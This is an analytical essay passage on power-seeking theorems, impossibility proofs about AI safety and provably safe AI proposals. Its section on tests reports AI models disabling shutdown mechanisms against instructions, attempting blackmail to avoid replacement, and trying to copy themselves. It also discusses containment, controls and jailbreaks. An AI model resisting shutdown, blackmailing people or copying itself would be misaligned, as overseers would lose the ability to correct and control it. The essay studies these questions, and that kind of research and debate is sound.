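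This resembles Reichenbach's coordinative definitions, because it ties the word "state" to something people can check. But engineers still choose the input. On a forum copy of the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a commenter described Pac-Man with only three states: the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after. With that input, staying alive offers no more options than dying. Turner answered that the game need not have one right encoding, and that to predict what an agent will do, people should apply the theorem to each encoding engineers might actually use. He thought it plausible that the choice would make little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown it.

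Another commenter's example suggests it can make a big difference. Take a sales chatbot whose state is the whole conversation so far, so that every message leads to a state that has never occurred before. If the agent can always send another message, the possible conversations form a tree with the same number of branches everywhere, so when rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed that optimal policies have no particular tendencies in this model. The commenter objected that a very capable chatbot might still take over the customer's computer to increase sales. Turner accepted that one reward function could favour this, but said there was no reason to think most would. AI language models also take text as input, so in a model of this kind the theorem gives no reason to expect them to seek power. If people can cut off the agent's output,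 the tree is no longer uniform and the result may change.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with a proposal for making AI safe. The proposal replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, where all it does is count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this would work, designers have an easy way to get rid of dangerous agents. The other possibility is that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what agents would do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

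Turner's reply establishes which states an agent can tell apart, but not that the agent's goals are likely to reward them differently. Changing one pixel in a camera image produces a different state, but the two images would have unrelated rewards under only a few goals. This matters because four states with a shared reward count as only one, as the last row of the table shows. Choosing between the second and third rows requires evidence about what agents' goals are like, which the theorem does not provide.

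### From most goals to likely goals

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its decision procedure only has to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect it towards other outcomes. Many imperfect decision procedures meet this condition. But "tend" still refers to how many settings lead to power-seeking, so the result does not show which setting a real training run will produce.

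Turner later criticised how people used the earlier paper. In an online comment, he said he sometimes fantasised about retracting it, so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are relevant in practice to predicting what trained systems do. He had also come to think that treating the reward in training as the trained system's goal was a mistake. Reward changes a system during training, but the resulting system may not have reward as its goal.

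Thorstad's objection to "most" would apply even to a perfect optimiser. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values gives a man who prefers to rob her, so half of the permutations favour robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime, though the man is no more dangerous than before. His values came from his upbringing, not a random shuffle, and Thorstad thinks that even imperfect training would make an intelligent machine's values far from random too.

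Turner and colleagues had raised a version of this objection themselves. They note in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and they point out in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to what people want to know, because training rewards may give no information about a situation that never came up in training. But the result still requires an assumption about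 how likely each of these goals is.

Image classifiers are a reason to be careful with that assumption. As Yudkowsky noted about smiles, a vast number of rules fit any set of labelled photographs. If training were equally likely to pick any of them, the classifier would be right only half the time on new photographs of smiles and non-smiles. Real classifiers do far better, so training strongly favours some rules over others. Counting the goals that fit the training data is therefore a poor way to estimate which one a machine will learn, though this doesn't show that training favours harmless goals.

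### Random goals without counting states

Two philosophers have asked how much of the argument holds if goals really are random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly selected desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and to keep their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the tendency to keep one's desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

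Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original argument. His agents face a series of choices and chance events that lead to final outcomes, and they maximise expected utility. Each position gives an agent a set of "lotteries", or probability distributions over outcomes, that it could bring about. One position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. If the more powerful position also lets the agent shift the probabilities in each of the other position's lotteries slightly in any direction, an agent with any preferences at all is practically certain to choose it, and would give something up or take some risk to get it.

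Survival roughly fits this definition. A living agent can choose not to act, so if we idealise slightly, it can bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, as well as other outcomes.

This definition avoids the problem of the four rooms because it compares sets directly. If every lottery available in one position is also available in the other, that remains true when someone merges several outcomes into one. Splitting outcomes may reveal that some lotteries were not available in both, but it cannot make the weaker position look stronger just by giving it more states. Tarsney's two broader definitions, which let outcomes be relabelled, do depend on how people divide up the outcomes.

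But the stricter definitions rarely apply. In the example with A, B and C, neither choice offers everything the other does, so the definitions don't rank them. Most real choices are like this. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that would be delighted with nine outcomes and hates the tenth prefers the first choice, with an expected utility of 1 against 0.92. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, with an expected utility of 0.25 against 0.11. Which choice is more common depends on how many agents would be satisfied with most of the outcomes.

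Tarsney thinks the argument is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most such agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The argument is much less useful for prediction in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other possibilities. More power for one agent also doesn't have to mean less for another. For example, if four friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggest, each has absolute power over the toppings.

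He also argues, fairly, against demanding exact probabilities, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he does not argue that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. So his theorems are a good answer to someone who thinks power would be useful only to agents with human-like ambitions, but not an estimate of how dangerous a particular AI system is.

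### Tests on AI models

Researchers can also observe what AI models do in situations where resources or survival would help them. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues report that a language model whose task was to make money sometimes tried to copy itself. In a simpler test for his 2026 paper, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and wrote that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. This is stronger evidence that the model understands what people would object to than of what it would do, because, as Thorstad says elsewhere in the paper, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

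In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave AI models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer, and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. They did so up to 97% of the time, even though they were instructed not to interfere. The rate varied a lot with the wording and placement of the instructions.

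That looks very much like the chess robot, but the models may have been trying to follow conflicting instructions rather than to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment. The resistance disappeared when they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Conflicting instructions would still be a safety problem, since people won't always word them perfectly, but the remedy would be different.

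Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave models a stronger reason to resist. In one test, a model handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement. In a variant that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, it tried blackmail in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it decided it was being tested.

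These experiments test whether particular AI models will resist shutdown or replacement in particular circumstances, and some clearly will. They don't test the claim about most goals, because a handful of companies trained all of these models, largely on human writing and for similar kinds of work, so the models are far from a random sample of possible goals. For the same reason, a model that passed every test would not be evidence against the theorems.

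## Proofs that safe or human-level AI is impossible

Other researchers have tried to prove the reverse of what Yudkowsky hoped for. Some have tried to show that nobody can prove an AI is friendly, and others that no machine can learn to be human-like from data. These proofs also start from definitions, so a correct one can mislead in the same way.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that someone has a mathematical proof from specified axioms, or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted to having only ever used it in the second, weaker sense, while Yampolskiy wanted proofs.

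### Legg's argument about powerful machines

In 2006 Shane Legg, then a doctoral student, sketched an argument that nobody could prove a powerful AI friendly. It relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A commenter on Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* summarised the argument roughly as saying that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, which Gödel's theorem rules out. According to Nintil, the sketch "wasn't solid", but Legg did prove a related theorem about prediction.

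In this theorem, a predictor is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any predictor, someone can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, and the sequence's complexity is at most slightly more than the predictor's length. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must be at least about n bits long.

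Suppose someone could prove, for n equal to a million, that a certain predictor has this ability. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one like this, then run the predictor that the proof was about. If the rules of the formal system and the search take 10,000 bits, and the number n takes another 20, the program is 10,020 bits long. But it would do everything the predictor does, so it should be about a million bits long. Because of this contradiction, no such proof can exist if the formal system proves only true statements. Predictors this good exist, but mathematicians working in that system cannot prove that any particular program is one.

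Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, concluded that Gödel incompleteness limits the mathematical study of prediction algorithms "and indeed intelligent systems in general". That goes well beyond the proof, which is about certifying that a predictor succeeds on *every* sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to defeat it. A practical predictor, such as a weather forecasting program, only has to succeed on the kind of data it is built for.

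A proof that an AI is safe may not need to show that it is powerful. The commenter suggested aiming for theorems of the form "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe". Similarly, a proof that a chess program makes only legal moves doesn't have to show that it will win. The commenter also doubted that proof was necessary, since nobody has proved that a laptop won't burst into flames. Nintil's author replied that an engineer can design a bridge for 1.5 times the expected load, but that such a margin is harder to build into a machine that might decide to change its own values. In a later note, the author was more optimistic about Friendly AI.

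Legg's other objections were practical. Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg argued that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things and would take longer than whoever built the first powerful AI. A reply pointed out that getting there faster is useless unless the plan leads somewhere good. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in the forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg wrote that betting on "a highly constrained horse", meaning one provably correct design, meant almost certain failure. These are forecasts about people and schedules, which no theorem could establish. The forecast about timing has held up so far, since companies have built very capable AI models and nobody has a definition of friendliness to prove anything about.

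### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. "Non-trivial" means only that some programs have the property and others don't.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file. To find out whether some program P ever stops, someone could write a new program that simulates P without letting it touch any files, and then deletes a file if the simulation ends. The new program deletes a file only if P stops, so the checker would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so no such checker can exist. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the same argument, with "harms humans" in place of "deletes a file", to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

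The standard answer is that nobody needs to check every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that engineers care about particular programs and regularly prove things about them. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A programmer can also choose a design that makes the proof easy, as in the sorting program that keeps its second list in order at every step.

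Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but expects people to face an arbitrary AI in practice. A top machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people, and its safety workshop 100, so about 1% of researchers work on safety. Yampolskiy calculates that even if they are ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance that one of them builds the first general AI is at most about 9%. That leaves about a 91% chance of "having to deal with an arbitrary AI".

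The arithmetic is fine, but the argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem, it means that the checker must work for every possible program. A program written without concern for safety is still one particular program, and some of its properties may be easy to prove. For instance, a typical language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, so it always finishes computing each word.

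A better argument, close to Yampolskiy's, is that the standard answer works best when a programmer writes the program and its proof together, and developers don't make neural networks that way. Proving that such a network is harmless may well be too hard for anyone, but for reasons other than Rice's theorem.

### "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy also offers his own proofs. He distinguishes several kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for orders, and has already stopped at a gym because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from exercise. Yampolskiy claims that no kind of control can guarantee both safety and control.

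To show that explicit control fails, he imagines giving the machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This is correct, but it applies equally to soldiers and dogs. A car that followed every order except this one would count as uncontrolled, even though the exception wouldn't matter to its passengers. Like von Neumann's theorem against hidden variables, the proof succeeds because its definition of control requires too much.

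The argument against delegated control is more serious, but it isn't a proof. Yudkowsky once proposed a machine that does what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people might want very different things from the people alive now, leaving the people alive now with neither control nor safety. That could happen, but he doesn't show that people's values would shift that far.

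Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict it. One problem with this proof is that people can use tools to make predictions. Someone with a second copy of a program, the same inputs and a fast enough computer can predict its every decision by running the copy first, without becoming more intelligent. Yampolskiy allows that statistical predictions could do better than chance.

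He concludes that AI can at best be made "safer", which he thinks is not enough when extinction is possible. But a design that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% would be very valuable, and even MIRI had not promised certainty.

### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a much more careful result. They define three terms:

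- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can be all three. For the proof, take a system A whose job is to tell whether programs always stop, and write a program G that works as follows:

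1. Run A on the code of G.
2. If A answers that G always stops, loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered that G always stops, G would loop forever and the answer would be false. A safe system never makes a false claim, so A doesn't give that answer, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that G stops. A can never correctly give that answer, so a human can solve a problem that A can't, and A is not an AGI.

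This version assumes that A always finishes and uses no randomness. To remove those assumptions, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that takes as inputs a program P and a record of a run of A on P. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying P, the program runs P on the same two inputs and returns the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0. If A certified this program, then the program, given its own code and the record of that certification, would have to return its own output with an extra "Not" in front, which is impossible.

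They also prove a version with a time limit, where the question is whether a program stops within T steps. A safe system needs almost T steps to answer correctly about the program built to defeat it. Even if T is a trillion, a person who trusts the system can prove the same answer in a few lines.

The mathematics is correct, so the proof's relevance to real machines depends on what the three terms mean. By this definition, a "safe" machine can give accurate instructions for making nerve gas to anyone who asks, but it can't get a single sum wrong.

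*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan's version for the 2026 FORC conference, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". Trust now means trust by a particular group of people. The main theorem and its proof are otherwise nearly the same. The paper also extends the result from whether a program stops to other non-trivial properties of its behaviour, such as whether it ever enters a "harmful" state. In 2025 Panigrahy and Sharan had said only that they believed this extension was possible. It concerns how well a system can judge other programs, and it assumes that the system itself never enters a harmful state, so it can hardly show that capable systems must be harmful.

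"Accurate" is a much better name than "safe" for a system that makes no false claims. If the proof works just as well with "accurate", it doesn't depend on the ordinary meaning of "safe". A reader who took the 2025 title to mean that a capable AI must be dangerous was relying on the word "safe", because the theorem doesn't show this.

The term "human-level" is still misleading. Suppose a mathematician never makes a false claim about programs, and some program can reproduce the mathematician's answers exactly. The same construction gives a program that loops forever if the mathematician says it stops. Colleagues who trust the mathematician can prove that it stops, but the mathematician can't say so without being wrong. By this definition, the mathematician is not a human-level reasoner. Panigrahy and Sharan write that they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish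 their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's claim that Gödel's theorem shows people have mathematical insight that no machine can have. A standard objection to that claim is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

Another odd consequence of the definition is that a system can stop being human-level without any change to its code. Suppose an accurate system meets the standard while nobody is sure whether to trust it. If an auditor then decides to trust it, the auditor can prove that the awkward program stops, and the system no longer meets the standard.

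Today's AI models do make false claims, so the main theorem doesn't apply to them. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that are only "calibrated", meaning that any probability they give that a program stops is within 0.25 of the true one. For any calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always declines to answer about it. This result doesn't require perfect accuracy, but it does require the system to be calibrated on every program. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of other problems.

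### Learning to be human-like

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw any number of examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds to new situations as a person might. The program only needs to do somewhat better than choosing at random.

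They prove that this task is intractable, meaning roughly that the time any general method needs grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could do the task quickly could also solve another problem that computer scientists already think is hard. In that problem, you are given strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some program shorter than K gets every label right, or no such program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to tell which.

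If the engineer had a fast learning method, they could apply it by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour. They would test the resulting program on, say, 1,000 new strings. If it got 600 right, the labels would almost certainly be predictable, because random guessing would almost never do that well. If it got about 500 right, they could conclude that the labels were unpredictable, because otherwise the method would have produced a more accurate program. But deciding whether the labels are predictable is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution to it would give fast solutions to every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that is impossible.

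Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems people build in the short run will be "at best decoys". Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The reduction needs the distribution D to be arbitrary, so it can include the labelled strings from the hard problem. But human behaviour is one particular distribution, and a proof that no method can learn every distribution doesn't show that no method can learn that one. The standard answer to Rice's theorem makes the same distinction between all cases and a particular one.

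Nothing in the reduction refers to people, so one could replace the situations with pictures of handwritten digits and the behaviour with the names of the digits. The same argument would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to read digits. But banks were already using neural networks to do this in the 1990s, which was possible because handwritten digits are far from arbitrary.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human behaviour is much more varied than handwriting, and that anyone who thinks a machine can learn it should explain what makes it easy enough. That's a reasonable challenge, but it replaces the theorem with a judgement about human behaviour. According to Guerzhoy, a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to prefer some patterns to others that fit the data equally well.

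By late 2026 AI models trained largely on human writing can hold long conversations, write most kinds of software and produce machine-checked proofs of famous theorems. These achievements don't show that NP-hard problems are easy. They don't contradict the theorem either, because it is about how the time needed grows as problems get larger, and no result at a fixed size can refute that. But the proof assumes that learning from human data is as hard as learning from the worst possible data, and the models make that premise look very unlikely, at least for the abilities people have tested. Someone could still insist that these models are not *really* human-like, but that argument would need a different theorem, because the definition in this proof required only performance somewhat better than chance.

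### When the assumption turns out to be false

Many impossibility results in computer science openly depend on an unproven assumption, often the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. The hypothesis is that every method takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero.

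In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The proof also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH.

One result that relied on SETH concerns edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps for strings of length n, or a trillion steps for two strings of a million letters. In their 2015 paper *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)*, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a method taking, say, n^1.9 steps would refute SETH.

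The proof and title of "Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)" would both remain correct if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) turned out to be false. But the theorem would no longer give any reason to think that edit distance is hard, nor would it give any reason to think that it's easy. Anyone who had cited the paper without the words in brackets would be left with an unsupported claim.

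The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it needs only the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which could be true even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. For example, a method that solved 3-SAT with n variables in 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis. With 10,000 variables it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still too many to run in practice.

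People believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis largely because researchers had looked for a faster method for decades and not found one. In Yudkowsky's terms, computer scientists had a proof of impossibility from an axiom, but they accepted the axiom mainly because nobody could see how to do what it ruled out.

### Choosing which requirement to drop

Impossibility proofs are useful to engineers because they show that some set of requirements can't all be met, so nobody wastes years trying. Rice's theorem, for example, shows that a program checker can't be automatic, always right and able to give an answer for every program. Engineers usually let the checker return "don't know", or make programmers supply a proof and reject any program that comes without one. Such a checker turns away some harmless programs, but the tradeoff is often worthwhile.

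Similarly, Panigrahy and Sharan's result is a good reason not to require an AI system to solve every problem that people who trust it can solve. People could accept that gap, or give the program the system can't solve to a second system that is allowed to assume the first is accurate. The second system would also have a program it can't solve, but most users would never need an answer about either program.

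The requirement to drop from van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is that a learning method should work on any data. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, any method that efficiently learns to imitate people must rely on some regularity in human behaviour that arbitrary data lack. What that regularity is would be a good question for cognitive science.

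## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs about machines acting in the world

Yudkowsky hoped to prove that a machine would keep a good goal. Newer proposals are about proving limits on what a machine can do, with little about its goals. One of them, *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), is by the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro, who had described the chess robot that resists being switched off. It starts from the idea that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible".

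In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and then rewrites them as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification people have chosen. Secure hardware checks the proof and blocks any program that lacks one. Similar checks would control physical devices. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, the DNA synthesiser would not make it and the drones would not spread it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs people end up running will not be neural networks, which they think are too messy to verify.

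Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought this and several similar plans under one name. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors. David Dalrymple worked at ARIA, a British government research agency, where he wrote the plan for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The framework adds three things to an AI system:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
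- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, for the AI in that world model.

The world model can give a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. For example, it can list everything a pedestrian might do without estimating how likely each action is. The proof then has to cover every action on the list. The verifier examines the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model, but not the real surroundings, so someone else has to check that the model matches them.

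### A drone and a forbidden zone

Suppose a delivery drone must stay out of the airspace around an airport. An unverified neural network plans the route, but a small separate program can override it and brake.

The world model has four assumptions. The drone never flies faster than 20 metres per second, its position reading is never wrong by more than 5 metres, and the override program checks that reading every tenth of a second. When the drone brakes, it slows by at least 4 metres per second every second. The specification is that the drone is never inside the zone. To meet it, the override program stops the drone whenever the measured distance to the zone falls below 60 metres, and then allows it only to hover or move away.

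The proof is short. At the last check before braking, the measured distance was at least 60 metres, so the true distance was at least 55. The drone can cover 2 metres before the next check, which leaves 53. A drone moving at speed v that slows at a rate b stops within

v²/2b = 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres,

so it stops at least 3 metres outside the zone.

The exact guarantee is that if the drone starts with a reading of at least 60 metres, it never enters the zone in any sequence of events the world model allows. This holds whatever the neural network tries to do, because the proof does not depend on the route. But the drone could still drop a parcel on someone's head without violating the specification. And if the world model is wrong, it may enter the zone:

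| What is wrong with the model | Worst result |
|---|---|
| The drone slows by only 3 m/s each second | it stops 14 m inside the zone |
| The position reading is wrong by 20 m | it stops 12 m inside |
| A tailwind pushes it to 25 m/s | it stops 26 m inside |
| The map shows the zone in the wrong place | it may fly straight in |

The spare 3 metres are enough if the brakes are up to about 5% weaker than the model assumes, so in Duhem's terms the derivation is stable over a narrow range. A wider margin would make it more stable but would mean fewer deliveries. No margin of this kind helps much if the map is badly wrong. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example of a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

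Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps will hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A ten-minute flight has 6,000 checks, so if ε is one in a million, the drone will stay out of the zone with probability at least 99.4%. Over a thousand flights, the guaranteed probability drops to 0.25%. The real risk is probably much lower than that implies, since most errors would happen far from the airport, but the proof does not show this. Someone also has to estimate ε by testing drones, because the proof cannot supply it.

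### The case for proving limits

People can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, so an untrusted AI could supply both a program and its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker only 300 lines long. In 2023 they expected AI to make such proofs much easier to produce, and Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show that they were right.

Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to verify. The drone's override program is simple and has the final say, so nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but fairly easy to specify that a self-driving car must not hit one.

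A narrow specification doesn't require a definition of goodness, so it would be valuable even if people never agreed on what "friendly" means. Tegmark and Omohundro list several that would be useful now. One is that nobody can get into a computer without a valid password, and another is that AI chips work only in permitted places. A third is that a chip stops unless it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could shut it down by withholding them.

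Tests alone cannot provide this kind of assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. This is a good argument for theory, though engineers did not need formal proofs to make bridges safer.

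Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call proof the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But the theorem guarantees a violation only in some situation that fits the axioms, which may not be the real one. A missing proof can therefore mean that the machine is unsafe, or just that the model leaves out what makes it safe. If the drone's world model left out the brakes, for example, nobody could prove that the drone would stop, however good its brakes were.

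### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a criticism of both papers. His first objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not directly to the world. NASA's engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only software faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

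He also thinks the most serious dangers are too complicated to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence cannot hurt anyone would require simulating the resulting virus in a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even with a perfect simulator, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson did not expect AI to solve these problems in time, since human experts had already spent decades on them.

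His last objection is about the fifth place where a derivation can fail, the difference between an artefact and its description. A buyer who checks a proof about a DNA synthesiser still can't tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a chip with a hidden capacitor that slowly charges whenever a program repeats a rare instruction, and eventually opens a back door. A proof about the intended circuit would not reveal the capacitor. They propose verified factories and designs that are easier to inspect. Dickson thinks such guarantees would need intensive, continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

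Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark wanted something much simpler than a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. A regulator could keep a list of approved sequences and sign each one cryptographically, and the synthesiser would refuse anything unsigned. The machine's specification would not refer to harm. A committee would have to decide which sequences are safe, as committees already do for dangerous laboratory work, and the proof would show only that the machine refuses sequences the committee has not approved.

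Another reply accused Dickson of attacking a claim nobody had made, since Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. They did, but one of their longer-term examples is a system that checks whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below some limit. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of an AI that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". Dickson's objections apply to these last two proposals, but have much less force against a machine that checks signatures.

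### Does known physics close the gap?

Dickson had written that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Omohundro answered that the fundamental laws of everyday physics are fully known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. The two theories fail in cases such as black holes and the early universe, but experiments have tested them up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts.

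Even if Omohundro is right about the laws of physics, they do not determine the initial conditions. Le Verrier had an adequate law of gravity for Uranus, but he also needed a century and a half of observations. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

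Knowing the laws does not give us a usable model either. One participant in the discussion, who agreed with Omohundro about the laws, said that simulating a single oxygen nucleus from its quarks was far beyond any existing supercomputer. Scientists instead use a series of approximations, for nuclei, atoms, materials and machines. Another participant objected that scientists usually choose these approximations partly by experimenting on the larger system. An engineer's confidence that a drone will stop in 50 metres comes from testing brakes. Kelvin knew the correct law of heat conduction, but he could not infer from it whether the rock inside the Earth moved.

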